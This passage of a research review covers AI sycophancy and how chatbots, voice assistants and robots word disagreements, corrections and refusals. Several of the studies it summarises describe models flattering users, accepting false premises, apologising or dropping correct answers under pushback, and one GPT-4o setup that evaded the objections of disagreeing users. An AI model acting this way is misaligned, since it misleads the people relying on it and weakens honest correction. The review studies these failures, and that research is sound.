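An agent can also base its disagreement on the views of real people. In *GroupEnvoy*, Hata, Chujo and colleagues (2026) had three Chinese students in Japan discuss how to prevent conflicts in an international dormitory. They gave the transcript, the students' plan and the students' backgrounds to an agent running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Small groups of Japanese students then worked on the same problem. Nine students could talk to the agent, and eight read a document with the same material. The agent's instructions forbade it to endorse a proposal that contradicted what the Chinese students had said, and required it to say when it was guessing.

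Seven of the nine interviewees found the agent responsive without being sycophantic, while the other two found it sycophantic. One of these two objected that if the AI smoothed over cultural differences, "it defeats the purpose." Three of the seven said elsewhere in their interviews that the agent had accommodated them or might be doing so. In all, five of the nine suspected some accommodation.

They may have been wrong. Two of the Chinese students reviewed the agent's 30 replies and found that 29 and 28 of them, respectively, matched what they had said or believed. The original discussion had also included an exercise in taking the Japanese students' perspective, so the agent may have been conveying real goodwill. But the reviewers checked only what the agent said, and it could still have left out their sharper objections. Someone who can't see the source can't tell honest agreement from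 flattery. The agent could reduce this problem by linking each claim to the passage that supports it.

The agent had no statistically significant advantage over the document on any psychological measure, though the groups were tiny. Unlike the document, the agent also led three students to stop trying to imagine the Chinese students' point of view because, as one put it, "GroupEnvoy would handle that for me".

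### Antagonism as a chosen mode

Cai, Arawjo and Glassman (2024), in *Antagonistic AI*, argue that some people would benefit from AI that is critical, dismissive or even rude. They note that people already seek unpleasant opposition in debate, sport and some forms of therapy, because it strengthens their ideas or prepares them for worse. They distinguish systems that compete with the user, those that attack the user's ideas, and those that attack the user's character or behaviour. Attacking ideas is the most direct answer to sycophancy, since an agent can insult users without correcting any of their mistakes.

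The three researchers drew their evidence from trying out prompts themselves and from a two-hour workshop in which 17 people invented antagonistic products. One researcher used a system that criticises every idea, and still uses it for brainstorming. Another described a personal problem to a chatbot, which replied flippantly that there were better things to do. The researcher put down the phone and did something else. They also had GPT-4 attack a draft of their paper. They were defensive at first, but revised the draft after reading its criticisms that they took ethics too lightly and had no evidence of benefits.

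Cai and colleagues set three conditions for using an antagonistic AI system. Consent means that people choose the antagonism, know what to expect and can stop it at any time. Someone who agrees to hear harsh criticism of a business plan has not agreed to insults about their identity. Context means that the system suits the person's state of mind and situation, which designers should check by asking the person, since sensors and software may misjudge it. Framing means that people understand the system's purpose, for example that a hostile character exists to help them rehearse a difficult conversation. Cai and colleagues also recommend that designers try the system on themselves first, let users adjust its severity, and offer a debriefing afterwards.

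These conditions don't resolve every objection. People can't fully consent to an experience they can't predict, and Cai and colleagues accept that someone may be hurt before pressing stop. An antagonistic model can also oppose good decisions. When one of them tried this approach with Meta's Llama 2, the model called quitting smoking "a stupid idea". This over-corrects for sycophancy, and warning users beforehand would not improve the advice. Winecoff (2025), in *Artificial Sweeteners*, supports the approach but expects people to abandon a system that seems to pick fights constantly. For users with mental health problems, Winecoff wants clinicians and, where it is safe, patients to help design the system.

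Letting users choose whether to be challenged also limits who benefits. Ryu and colleagues found that people who had already made up their minds tended to want validation, so those with the most to gain from a challenge may be the least likely to choose one.

### Warnings and settings

A gentler approach is to tell users about the chatbot's behaviour instead of changing it. Legislators are considering warning labels for AI, particularly to protect minors. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested three banners in an experiment with 2,610 people. One said only that the user was talking to an AI, another warned of sycophancy, and the third warned of both sycophancy and its possible effects on relationships and well-being. Each banner stayed on screen throughout the conversation.

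The basic notice had no detectable effect on any measure. Warnings about sycophancy changed how people saw the chatbot and made them less dependent on it, but did not make them less susceptible to its influence. A warning did help Chandra and colleagues' simulated user, because that user could calculate how much to discount each message. A permanent banner doesn't help real people do this, because it looks the same whether the answer below it is sound or flattering.

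More specific notices remain proposals. An interface could flag individual replies that are too agreeable, but it would need a more reliable judge than the two models whose judgments differed so widely in EduFrameTrap. An interface could also disclose when an answer depends on information about the user. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reversing the preference recorded in a user's profile flipped 94.8% of responses to the opposite side. The test used queries that had already produced sycophantic answers, so the figure doesn't describe ordinary use. Still, a button that showed the answer without the profile would be more informative than a general notice about personalisation.

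Another proposal is to let users set how much the agent challenges them. Naveed and Fain showed that system prompts can produce distinct levels of agreement, but they assigned the levels rather than letting people choose. A setting also helps only people who realise they need it. One student in Bo's debugging experiment, who had relied too much on the agreeable chatbot, explained, "I didn't ask for alternative ideas so it didn't give me any." Others may prefer affirmation, as many did in the experiment by Ibrahim's team, so the default level would probably matter more than the range of levels available.

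### Comparing the options

| Option | Evidence | Effort for the user | Risk that people switch it off or ignore it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting statements as questions | Less sycophancy in scripted tests of three models | None | Low, unless the rewrite changes their meaning |
| Friction | More ownership and usually better recall among 24 people; accuracy untested | High | High; some cheated, and many wanted an off switch |
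| Devil's advocate | More revision than unaided review among 45 students; no clear gain over a written guide | Moderate | Moderate; most shielded some ideas |
| Agent for an absent group | No significant advantage over a document among 17 students | Moderate | Moderate; some left the thinking to the agent |
| Antagonistic mode | Designers' own trials and a workshop | High, and partly emotional | High; only volunteers would use it |
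| Warning banner | No reduction in influence among 2,610 people | Almost none | High; people can read it and still be swayed |
| Challenge setting | No test of people choosing their own level | Low | High; people may choose comfort |

Rewriting is the best candidate for a default because it requires no effort from the user and addresses sycophancy directly. A devil's advocate suits a deliberate review, such as one held just before a group commits to a plan, when people expect objections and have time to weigh them. Friction suits study, where effort is part of the purpose.

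The evidence for rewriting is also the furthest from real use, since no experiment has yet had people read the rewritten answers. Bo's debugging task would be a good first test, because researchers could score the repaired programs with and without the rewrite.

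## How an agent words its disagreement

An agent's tone can vary independently of its verdict. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (Isley, Gaebler and colleagues, 2026) compares four replies to a user who likes a poem that the agent would have called weak if the user had given no opinion. In two of them the agent keeps its verdict, either acknowledging the poem's appeal and then naming its flaws, or saying that the poem is bad and the user is wrong to like it. In the other two the agent abandons its verdict, either warmly, by acknowledging the appeal and calling the poem excellent, or curtly, by saying only that it likes the poem. An agent's tone therefore doesn't show whether it has given way to the user.

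### One correction in five wordings

In 1987, the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson set out the main options for wording disagreement in a theory of politeness that builds on Goffman's idea of face. Telling people they are wrong threatens their positive face, and telling them what to do threatens their negative face. A speaker can say either directly, soften it, hint at it or say nothing. As *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) summarises the theory, the choice depends on the difference in power between the two people, how well they know each other, and how much the speaker is asking.

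Suppose a user has a cold and plans to take some leftover antibiotics, which don't work against the viruses that cause colds.

| Strategy | What the agent might write | What the user could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | "Antibiotics won't help. Viruses cause colds, and antibiotics only work against bacteria." | Nothing |
| Softened, for positive face | "It makes sense to want this over quickly. Antibiotics won't help, though, because a virus causes a cold." | Very little |
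| Softened, for negative face | "It's up to you, but antibiotics might not be the best fit for a cold." | That they don't work at all |
| Indirect | "People are often surprised by what antibiotics can't treat." | That this applies to their cold |
| Silent | "Rest and plenty of fluids will help too." | The whole correction |

The first softened reply is kind to the person without changing the claim, while the second weakens the claim. A word or two can make a disagreement vague. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) lists "I kind of disagree" among the indirect strategies because of the words "kind of".

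### Questions that take a mistake for granted

Language models often use the silent strategy when a question rests on a false assumption. Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß tested this with German politics in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know* (2025). They wrote 882 loaded questions based on four parties' positions on 38 policies, taken from the Wahl-O-Mat, an official tool that helps voters compare parties. One question was whether voters resented the far-right AfD's opposition to permanent border controls, which the party in fact supports. Llama 3 8B replied that many voters did seem angry about the AfD's opposition.

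GPT-4o accepted the false assumption in 41% of its answers and rejected it in 38%. Mistral 7B accepted it in 64% and rejected it in 10%. Nearly half of Llama's answers were too unclear to classify.

Ignorance explains only part of this. The researchers also asked about each fact directly six times. Even when GPT-4o answered correctly all six times, it consistently rejected the false assumption in only 53% of the loaded questions. GPT-4o and Mistral were also much more accurate on direct questions when the right answer was yes (90% and 80%) than when it was no (64% and 43%). Lachenmaier and colleagues see a resemblance to the way people avoid contradiction to save face. But a general habit of saying yes would produce the same pattern. Most questions that people write also rest on true assumptions, so a model trained on human text might learn to accept whatever a question assumes.

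Newer models still fail to challenge many false claims. Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026), in *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, turned about 13,000 claims into messages that ranged from neutral questions to demands for an article proving the claim. Models that reason before answering, including GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, failed to challenge 26–42% of the false claims. When the message demanded an article, they failed to challenge 37–70%, though a model that wrote the article was also following an instruction.

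Reasoning helped a little, but sometimes it also did harm. With reasoning, Qwen 3 8B challenged 67% of false claims, up from 55%, but supported only 70% of true claims, down from 77%. Similarly, *Don't `Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (2026) reports that adding a separate check for false assumptions makes a model worse at answering questions in general if the check is weak.

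A second model could instead check the finished reply for missing corrections. *How Hypocritical Is Your LLM judge?* (Sieker and Zarrieß, 2026) found that models were generally better at judging whether a reply had rejected a false assumption than at rejecting one themselves. But the judges' instructions stated the false assumption, which a checker in a real product would have to find first.

### Orders, suggestions and slips

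Designers soften corrections partly to avoid reactance, or resistance to being pushed. Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026), in *Polite But Boring?*, measured this with 158 people in a study published in January 2026. Participants imagined that they were about to do something against advice they had decided to follow, such as eating fast food after a diagnosis of high blood pressure. They told a chatbot their plan, and it tried to change their mind in one of three styles:

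- The direct chatbot gave orders, such as "You should not buy a new larger television."
- The polite chatbot made suggestions, often with "perhaps" or "have you considered".
- The third chatbot used what the researchers call verbal leakage. It began to criticise the plan, hesitated with an "um", and corrected itself with a milder suggestion.

Each person went through two scenarios, one about their own life and one about society, such as whether to vote.

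| Response (ratings from 1 to 7) | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Threat to freedom | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Surprise | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Attention and reflection | 3.28 | 3.39 | 3.48 |
| Persuasiveness | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Said they would change their plan | 11% | 33% | 22% |

The polite chatbot angered people least and persuaded them best. One participant who received an order wanted to watch television "just to spite the algorithm, even though I knew it was correct". But many people found the polite chatbot bland, some wanted it to be firmer, and one expected to forget its message.

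Cox and colleagues describe a trade-off between reactance and engagement. Their evidence for greater engagement comes mainly from participants' comments that the chatbot with verbal leakage was funnier and more human. Ratings of attention and reflection did not differ significantly between the styles, and some participants found the leakage rude or took it as a sign that the chatbot was unreliable.

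The experiment also didn't fully separate how the agent spoke from what it said. The polite messages often gave a reason or a specific alternative, such as a veggie wrap, while the direct ones mostly gave a bare instruction. "You should not eat that" threatens a person's freedom more than "that meal has more salt than your doctor advised", though both are equally direct. So the results are good evidence against giving orders but weaker evidence against stating facts plainly. They also may not apply to refusals, since Cox and colleagues cite research in which people generally preferred robots to refuse improper requests directly.

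### The same facts in a blunter voice

Mathur, Rahman and Desai (2026), in *Tell Me Why, When, and How*, controlled the content more closely. In their study, 140 Americans, aged 66 on average, watched and listened to illustrated scenes in which a voice assistant called Robin gave an older man reminders and emergency alerts, then explained them. Robin's personality varied between groups, but the facts and the synthetic voice stayed the same. When the bin was full, the agreeable Robin said it "thought a reminder while you are nearby might be helpful", while the less agreeable one said "Take it out now."

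People rated the less agreeable Robin lower on empathy, likeability, trust, satisfaction with its explanations, and willingness to adopt and rely on it. The effect on trust was moderate. About two times in three, a person who heard the agreeable version would give a higher trust rating than a person who heard the less agreeable one. Intelligence ratings did not detectably differ, but many were already at the top of the scale, which would make a small difference hard to see.

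Robin's explanations earned slightly higher ratings for intelligence and trust when they cited current sensor readings than when they cited past conversations, but not for empathy or likeability. Better evidence may therefore do more than a warmer tone to make an agent seem competent when it disagrees.

Robin never told anyone they were wrong, so the study shows the downside of bluntness, not of disagreement. More friendliness also may not always earn more trust, since compliments made the adaptive agent in Sun and Wang's experiment seem less authentic.

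### Receptiveness without deference

Psychologists use the term conversational receptiveness for language that shows a willingness to engage with an opposing view, without having to concede anything. In 2020, Yeomans and colleagues identified features of wording that make people seem receptive. A later framework summarised four of them with the acronym HEAR: hedge, emphasise agreement, acknowledge the other view, and reframe in positive terms.

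Isley and colleagues built a score from these and six other markers. A language model rates each marker in a reply from 0 to 4, and the score is the weighted sum of these ratings. The weights come from 2,860 texts that people had rated for receptiveness. The examples below apply the markers to the antibiotics conversation.

| Marker | Example | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Inviting the person to explain | "What happened when you took them before?" | +0.179 |
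| Acknowledging their view | "I can see why you'd want to try them." | +0.130 |
| Emphasising agreement | "We both want you well by Monday." | +0.117 |
| Hedging | "I think they're unlikely to help." | +0.107 |
| Reframing positively | "Let's find something that eases the cough." | +0.042 |
| Explicit disagreement | "I disagree." | −0.084 |
| Flat denial | "That's not true." | −0.103 |
| Belittling words | "You're just panicking." | −0.118 |
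| Hostile questions | "How can you possibly believe that?" | −0.122 |
| Contempt | "That's pathetic." | −0.351 |

At full strength, explicit disagreement lowers a reply's score by 0.34 points, acknowledging the person's view raises it by 0.52, and contempt lowers it by 1.40. An agent can therefore say "I disagree" and still score well if it also shows that it understood the person's view. The score is only a rough guide, since its correlation with human ratings was 0.48.

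The researchers first used it to examine tests of social sycophancy. They took Reddit comments that told a poster they were in the wrong and had GPT-5.6 Terra rewrite them to be more receptive. The verdict stayed the same in 97.9% of cases, yet the rewrites scored much higher for sycophancy on a combination of three ELEPHANT measures and a measure of positivity. This supports Pulipaka and colleagues' criticism that ELEPHANT penalises acknowledgement. However, the check counted a verdict as unchanged even if "you're in the wrong" had become a milder version of the same judgement.

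In the September 2026 study, 200 people compared original replies with receptive rewrites. Both versions told the poster they were in the wrong. Rewriting human comments raised their quality ratings by 1.50 points out of 7, and people thought the poster would be more likely to listen. Participants who blamed the poster preferred the rewrites just as clearly. Rewriting chatbot replies raised their ratings by only 0.13 points.

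The difference makes sense because Reddit comments are often insulting and chatbots are already fairly receptive. For current products, the experiment is better evidence for keeping receptive language than for adding more of it. The participants were also bystanders predicting how someone else would react, and their predictions may differ from how people react when they are criticized themselves.

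### Deciding first, rewording afterwards

A developer who asks a model to be more receptive may also make it more deferential. To test for this, Isley and colleagues gave models each quarrel twice, once in the poster's own words and once as a neutral account in the third person. They calculated

$$S = P(\text{neutral account brings more blame}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P(\text{equal blame})$$

A score of 0.5 means that hearing the story from the poster makes no difference overall, and a higher score means that it makes the model more lenient toward the poster. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 0.47 and Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.49. When the researchers told the models to be receptive, the scores rose to 0.56 and 0.54. For Claude, 0.56 means that the share of cases in which it blamed the poster more after reading the neutral version was 12 percentage points larger than the share in which it blamed the poster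 less.

The alternative was to have the model write its reply first, then reword it in a separate step without changing the judgement. Both models' replies became much more receptive, but the models' scores hardly changed (0.48 for Claude and 0.50 for Gemini). At least for quarrels, this is more reliable than asking for a tactful answer in one step. The researchers tested only whether models favour the person telling the story, so a user who keeps objecting might still get the model to change its judgement.

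### Apologising without conceding

In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (September 2026), Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues classify what models write when they have to word their disagreement again after a user objects. They prepared 210 questions on health, law, finance, politics, religion, science and history, and had 14 models answer them. A scripted user then challenged each answer, for example by disputing its truth, its evidence or the model's right to give advice. The challenges ranged from mild ("I don't think that's quite right") to strong ("That's completely false").

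Alnasser and colleagues label four things separately in each of the 32,340 replies: what happens to the original claim, whose authority the reply relies on, how it treats the user, and what support it offers. They also record whether each reply contains an apology.

Models kept their claim in 65.0% of replies, softened it in 18.4%, dropped it in 15.1% and replaced it with another in 1.5%. A model that gave up its claim therefore usually left the user without an answer. Although most replies kept the claim, 85% validated the user through apology, praise or expressions of agreement, and only 2.3% openly pushed back.

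Apology and concession were only weakly related. Models kept their claim in 58.7% of replies with an apology and 68.1% of those without one. About a third of replies contained an apology, so models apologised and kept their claim in roughly one reply in five. The share of replies with an apology rose from 22.5% to 42.4% as the challenge got stronger.

About 96% of the first answers to questions of fact were correct, so keeping the claim was usually right on those questions. But a user who reads "You're absolutely right, I apologise" may reasonably think the agent has changed its mind, even if the next sentence repeats the original answer. The study had no human participants, so it can't show how often this happens.

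Models can also soften a disagreement by sending the user to someone else. In health advice, 57% of replies deferred to an outside expert or source, compared with 6% of replies to factual questions across all subjects. Recommending a doctor is often sensible, but it can let an agent avoid repeating that the user's plan is bad.

Even trained readers find softened claims hard to identify. Two human annotators agreed only moderately on what had happened to the original claim (0.54 after correcting for chance), and much of their disagreement was about how far a reply had revised it. If experts looking for a softened claim can't agree on whether they have found one, an ordinary user may well miss it.

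### What to soften

The evidence is strongest for leaving out contempt and orders. Contempt lowers the receptiveness score more than any other marker, orders provoked the most resistance to otherwise sensible advice, and blunt commands reduced trust in Robin when the facts were the same. Evidence also supports acknowledging the user's view, although the experiments tested this together with other changes.

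Hedging makes a reply seem more receptive, but it is risky because it also expresses doubt. A user can't tell whether "antibiotics might not help" reflects weak evidence or politeness. An agent should therefore hedge only when it is uncertain, and show tact in what it says about the person. If it apologises, it should say what for and then repeat its answer plainly: "I'm sorry that was abrupt. Antibiotics still won't help with a cold."

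None of the experiments with people tested whether participants had understood the correction. The experiments measured anger, trust, preference and intentions, and a reply so gentle that nobody notices the disagreement could do well on several of those measures. Researchers could test for this by asking each participant afterwards whether the agent had agreed with them.

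## Voice, avatars and robots that disagree

A spoken reply conveys tone as well as words, and a robot can also nod, look away or correct someone in front of their family. *Robotic Sycophancy* (2026), a review from the Human-Robot Interaction conference, calls sycophancy in social robots an emerging threat because language models now let robots talk almost fluently. Its main concerns are that sycophantic robots could sway people's decisions and win more trust than they deserve. The review covers 23 older and recent studies and identifies dimensions of sycophancy, constructs to study and measures to use as groundwork for future experiments. It reaches no conclusion on whether having a body makes sycophancy more harmful.

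Two earlier comparisons give the concern some basis, though neither was about agreement or disagreement. According to *Understanding Large-Language Model (LLM)-powered Human-Robot Interaction* (2024), people have tended to trust and enjoy physical robots more than text, voice or virtual agents, though their preferences also depended on the task. *Understanding Public Perceptions of AI Conversational Agents* (2024) cites an experiment by Kontogiorgos and colleagues in which people rated a social robot more intelligent than a smart speaker.

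### A spoken argument about feminism

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had people in Britain discuss feminism aloud with GPT-4o. The 616 participants rated their opinion before and after, from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Three groups talked to the model for about ten minutes and could interrupt it. The researchers gave the model no position to defend with one group and told it to defend opposing positions with the other two. A fourth group recorded their own views without talking to a model.

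| GPT-4o's assigned position | Shift in opinion, compared with the recording group | Conversations judged sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.37 | 98.2% |
| Not far enough | −0.96 | 87.4% |
| Too far | +0.38 | 86.9% |

Another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read the transcripts and labeled a conversation sycophantic if GPT-4o reinforced the user's opinion or softened its objections so much that the opinion went effectively unchallenged. People in sycophantic conversations felt that GPT-4o agreed with them more, felt better about the conversation, and found GPT-4o more persuasive, but their opinions did not change detectably more or less than other people's.

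Agreement would push feminists and their critics in opposite directions, and an average could hide this, so Frantzi and colleagues also checked whether the effect of sycophancy depended on a person's starting opinion. They found no significant evidence that it did (p = 0.154), and the estimate pointed slightly towards moderation. But only about 40 of the 452 conversations were free of sycophancy, which left little to compare. The researchers also observed sycophancy rather than assigning it, so a friendly participant might have both drawn more praise from the model and enjoyed the conversation more. Still, the result fits the text experiments by Rathje and colleagues, in which validation mainly affected enjoyment and one-sided facts affected opinions.

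Spoken disagreement did not provoke a general backlash. When the model had no assigned position or argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it had the largest effect on people who disagreed with it.

The "poker face" in the title refers to how the model behaved when its case was weak. When it argued that feminism had gone too far, it addressed the stated reasons of 91.7% of users who agreed with it but only 24.5% of those who disagreed. It also hedged more and changed the subject more often with them than with the other groups, yet people rated it about as persuasive. Listeners can't scroll back to check whether a question was answered, so speech might make evasion harder to notice. The experiment had no group that typed, so it can't show whether speech made a difference.

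### The same model with and without a face

*To Embody or Not* (Wang, Quek and colleagues, 2025) compared a text agent with a realistic, speaking male avatar. Twenty students in Singapore ranked items for surviving a plane crash, first alone and then with an agent. Both agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, with instructions to be confident and to change position only when convinced. Both often gave in at once anyway. When one participant ranked salt alongside water, the avatar wrongly replied that salt tablets were "basically essential for human survival".

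The students rated the text agent 4.26 out of 7 for competence and the avatar 3.54. Seventeen of the 20 found the text agent useful for the task, compared with eight for the avatar. Six complained that the avatar didn't push back, and two said the same of the text agent. One student had wanted different opinions from the avatar, but said "he gave just my own ones back to me". Another described similar behaviour from the text agent more kindly, saying "I found them agreeable."

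Wang and colleagues suggest that a human face makes people less forgiving of sycophancy, much as compliments made an adaptive agent seem less authentic in Sun and Wang's experiment. This is plausible, but the experiment can't rule out other explanations. Everyone met the avatar in a desert scenario and the text agent in a frozen one, and the researchers acknowledge that people in Singapore may be better at spotting bad advice about heat. The avatar spoke while the other agent wrote, so the voice may have mattered more than the face. The researchers didn't count how often each agent gave in. They also tested six qualities, and the result for competence (p = 0.01) might not remain significant after a strict correction for multiple tests.

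Making an agent seem more present does not always improve people's opinion of it. In *Auditorily Embodied Conversational Agents*, Cheng, Bloch and colleagues (2026) placed an agent's voice at a point in the room and added sound effects. People felt more strongly that the agent was there with them, but thought it paid them less attention.

In *The Effects of Embodiment and Personality Expression on Learning*, Sonlu, Bendiksen and colleagues (2024) separately varied the personality and embodiment of a language-model tutor. The tutor was either both outgoing and agreeable or neither. It appeared as dialogue alone, as an animated person who showed personality only through dialogue, or as one who also showed it through face and gestures. A related paper, *Effects of Embodiment and Personality*, reports that people viewed every version positively but found the outgoing, agreeable ones more engaging.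 An agreeable manner is different from agreeing with mistakes, so to test sycophancy, this design would need a tutor that endorses some errors and corrects others.

### Liking an agent and following it

An agent that people like may still fail to change their minds. Georgia Tech's *AI Shouldn’t Try to Be Your Friend* (2025) describes four experiments by the psychologist Sidney Scott-Sharoni:

- People answered trivia questions, saw an AI agent's answer, and could then change their own. The more humanlike they rated the agent, the less often they changed.
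- A voice agent took part in moral decisions, such as what to do about a restaurant bill that was too low. People liked the humanlike version better but followed the robotic one more.
- In a game where each side can cooperate or betray the other, people became less cooperative over time with a humanlike agent but stayed steady with a robotic one.
- In a driving simulation, people did not consistently obey either kind.

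Scott-Sharoni attributes the pattern to automation bias, the tendency to see machines as more objective than people. If so, a humanlike manner could make a correction more pleasant but less effective. The trivia experiment is the most relevant, since changing an answer means accepting that the agent is right. As described, though, it links people's own ratings of how humanlike the agent was to their behaviour, and those who gave higher ratings may have differed in other ways.

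The university's account omits effect sizes and how often the agents were right, which matters because following an agent less is an improvement only when the agent is wrong. The results also seem to conflict with those of Mathur and colleagues, whose participants said they would rely less on a blunt voice assistant. But those participants only watched scenes, while Scott-Sharoni recorded what people did.

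### Robots that refuse

Most research on robots that object is about refusing orders. In *Why and How Robots Should Say ‘No’*, Briggs, Williams and colleagues argue that robots must be able to reject commands that could cause harm, and that how they phrase the rejection matters.

In *Tact in Noncompliance*, Jackson, Wen and Williams (2019) tested whether the force of a refusal should match the seriousness of the request. They showed 58 people videos of Pepper, a humanoid robot with scripted lines, teaching two students the game Battleship. When one student left the room, the other asked Pepper either to give a hint or to check the absent student's wallet for money. Pepper replied with a pointed question ("Are you sure that you should be asking me to look in her wallet?") or a rebuke that called the request wrong.

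Pepper clearly became less likeable only when it rebuked the student for wanting a hint. There was weak evidence that people found the rebuke appropriate for the wallet request and the question too soft. Jackson and colleagues recommend erring on the gentle side, but they consider only the robot's popularity. A soft reply may leave the robot just as popular and still fail to stop someone going through a wallet.

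A reply that doesn't object to a request can suggest consent. In Jackson and Williams (2020), *Enabling Morally Sensitive Robotic Clarification Requests*, 80 people watched someone ask the robot Pepper to steal a cash box. In one video Pepper asked whether the person meant the green box or the red one, and in the other it said it could not steal either. People who heard the clarifying question considered the theft more permissible, and thought that Pepper did too. A chatbot makes a similar mistake when it answers a loaded question without challenging the assumption behind it.

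The software asked about a theft it would later have refused because it worked out which object a person meant before it checked whether the act was allowed. Jackson and Williams had it check every possible meaning first and ask only about the permissible ones. Their experiment had no group that saw the request without a reply, so it can't show whether the question weakened people's objection to stealing or the refusal strengthened it.

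For Mott, Fanganello and Williams (2024), in *What a Thing to Say!*, 31 people sat with a real Furhat, a robot with a projected face. They played a worker who asks it to tamper with a colleague's pay code, cheat on a task, agree that the colleague is unqualified, or play a prank. The robot gave one of four scripted refusals. Mott, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *We Don’t Ask Such Things*, repeated the experiment online with videos and 200 people, who gave these average ratings out of 7:

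| Refusal | What the robot said, in whole or part | Likely to be effective | Appropriate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | "No, that is absolutely wrong. Your request is unacceptable." | 5.17 | 5.76 |
| Formal | "I am sorry... on this team, we don't ask such things." | 5.13 | 6.14 |
| Familiar | "Well, aren't you trying to get us written up today?" | 4.63 | 5.24 |
| Vague | "I'm surprised you asked that! What a thing to say." | 4.05 | 5.14 |

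People also rated the formal refusal the most polite of the four, so a robot can be courteous without being unclear. One participant asked how anyone hearing the vague reply was "supposed to know whether that's a yes or no".

The researchers recommend "bounded proportionality", matching a refusal's firmness to the seriousness of the request but using only direct wordings. Their evidence supports directness much better than proportionality. They did not find in either experiment that harsher refusals seemed better proportioned to worse requests and milder refusals to less serious ones. They suggest that their requests may not have varied enough in seriousness.

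The request to call a colleague unqualified comes closest to inviting sycophancy. Online, the preference for direct refusals did not depend on the request, so it probably held for this one too. But the robot objected to being asked and never said whether the colleague was qualified.

### Correcting someone in front of others

People usually talk to a chatbot alone, but a robot's objection may have an audience. Wen and Williams (2022), in *Hidden Complexities in the Computational Modeling of Proportionality*, propose a simple formula for whether a rebuke is worth making:

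$$U = \sum_i \left(|S - S_i| - |S - S_c|\right) - \sum_i I_i F$$

The sums cover everyone present, including the offender. $S$ is how serious the offence really is, $S_i$ is how serious person $i$ thinks it is, and $S_c$ is how serious the rebuke makes it sound. $F$ is the rebuke's threat to the offender's face, and $I_i$ is how much the offender cares about looking good to person $i$. The first sum measures how far the rebuke corrects people's views, and the second measures the offender's embarrassment.

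Suppose someone insults a colleague. The insult's true seriousness is 6, the offender rates it 2, and the robot's rebuke conveys a 6. Each person present, including the offender, adds 1.5 to the embarrassment. The rebuke's value is the total correction to people's ratings minus the embarrassment. In private, that is 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. If four other people are present and already rate the insult 6, the rebuke corrects only the offender, and its value is 4 − 7.5 = −3.5. If those four also rate it 2, the value is 20 − 7.5 = 12.5.

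The formula thus favours public correction when the onlookers need correcting too. A robot tutor would face a similar choice when one pupil in a class has a misconception. Wen and Williams call the model naive and have no data to support it. They point out that embarrassment probably does not grow in proportion to the size of the audience, and that a victim may not want a robot to speak for them.

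### Kind refusals and the user's last word

Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, built a benchmark in which simulated robots learn when to refuse risky commands. To find out how people judge refusals, they asked 54 people, most of them young and living in Ukraine, to read ten short scenes. In one, a supervisor told a robot to carry an overloaded crate, and the robot either obeyed, refused empathically by voicing concern that someone could get hurt, or refused constructively by offering to fetch a dolly. Average trust was 2.84 out of 7 for obeying, 6.11 for the empathic refusal and 6.20 for the constructive one.

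People clearly preferred a robot that refused a dangerous order. The ratings can't show whether expressing empathy or offering an alternative helped, because nobody rated a plain "no". Because every order was dangerous, the scenes also can't show how people react to needless refusals, the robot equivalent of over-correction.

In the simulation, the robot's score for judging when to refuse fell from 0.81 to 0.46, where 1 is perfect, when it could neither ask for clarification nor suggest an alternative. But people in Jackson and Williams's experiment took a clarifying question as a sign that the robot might help with a theft. The formula for the simulated person's trust includes no penalty for such a question, so a robot trained in the simulation would not learn to avoid that risk.

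*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) argues that users should be able to override some of a robot's refusals, because robots will sometimes refuse wrongly. The robot would give its reasons, and the user would then show that they have the authority to insist and accept liability. Users could override a refusal that protects only themselves, or one that rests on ethics or law, but not if the act would endanger bystanders, who have not agreed to the risk. They could override refusals that protect the machine or its schedule only in an emergency.

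The argument about bystanders applies more widely than the proposal allows. One of the paper's examples of an ethical refusal is a robot that won't prepare phishing emails. The recipients of those emails have not agreed to anything either, and a user's promise to accept liability would not protect them. The paper is an argument about design and includes no experiment.

### Refusing an order and disputing a belief

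A robot that refuses an order withholds its help, while a correction leaves people free to act as they like. Refusals can also have different grounds from corrections. Slavkovik and colleagues summarise an earlier scheme in which a robot checks whether it knows how to carry out an order, is able to, can do so now, has a duty to, and is allowed to under its rules. None of these checks is about whether the user is right. A care robot could therefore refuse to hand over a second dose of medicine and still agree with a user who says that antibiotics cure colds.

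A user with enough authority can override a robot's objection and make it proceed, but can't make a false claim true. A tutor can respect a student's choice by letting them submit a wrong answer, but it is being sycophantic if it tells them the answer is right.

Participants in the refusal experiments also had little at stake. They watched someone else interact with a robot, read about one or played a role, so the robot never contradicted their own beliefs.

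One design does concern a person's own judgement. Jeong and Hoffman (2020), in *Face-work for Human-Agent Joint Decision-Making*, describe a simulated robot arm that ranks survival items together with a user. It scores each possible move as

$$\text{value} = (C - D) \times F$$

where $C$ counts the pairs of items in the order the robot prefers, $D$ is the distance from the robot's own ranking, and $F$ stands for tact. $F$ is 2 if the move puts an item where both parties want it, 0 if it undoes the user's last move or repeats one of the robot's own, and 1 otherwise. If a user has just added a useless compass in third place, the robot should not take it straight off again, though it may move it down. (As written, the rule can backfire. When $C - D$ is negative for every move, a tactless move scores 0 and wins.)

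In this design, the robot changes its answer as well as its wording to be tactful, which is likely to make it mildly sycophantic. Jeong and Hoffman planned to test whether the design maintained trust, but not whether the final rankings were good.

### Whether a body makes disagreement more acceptable

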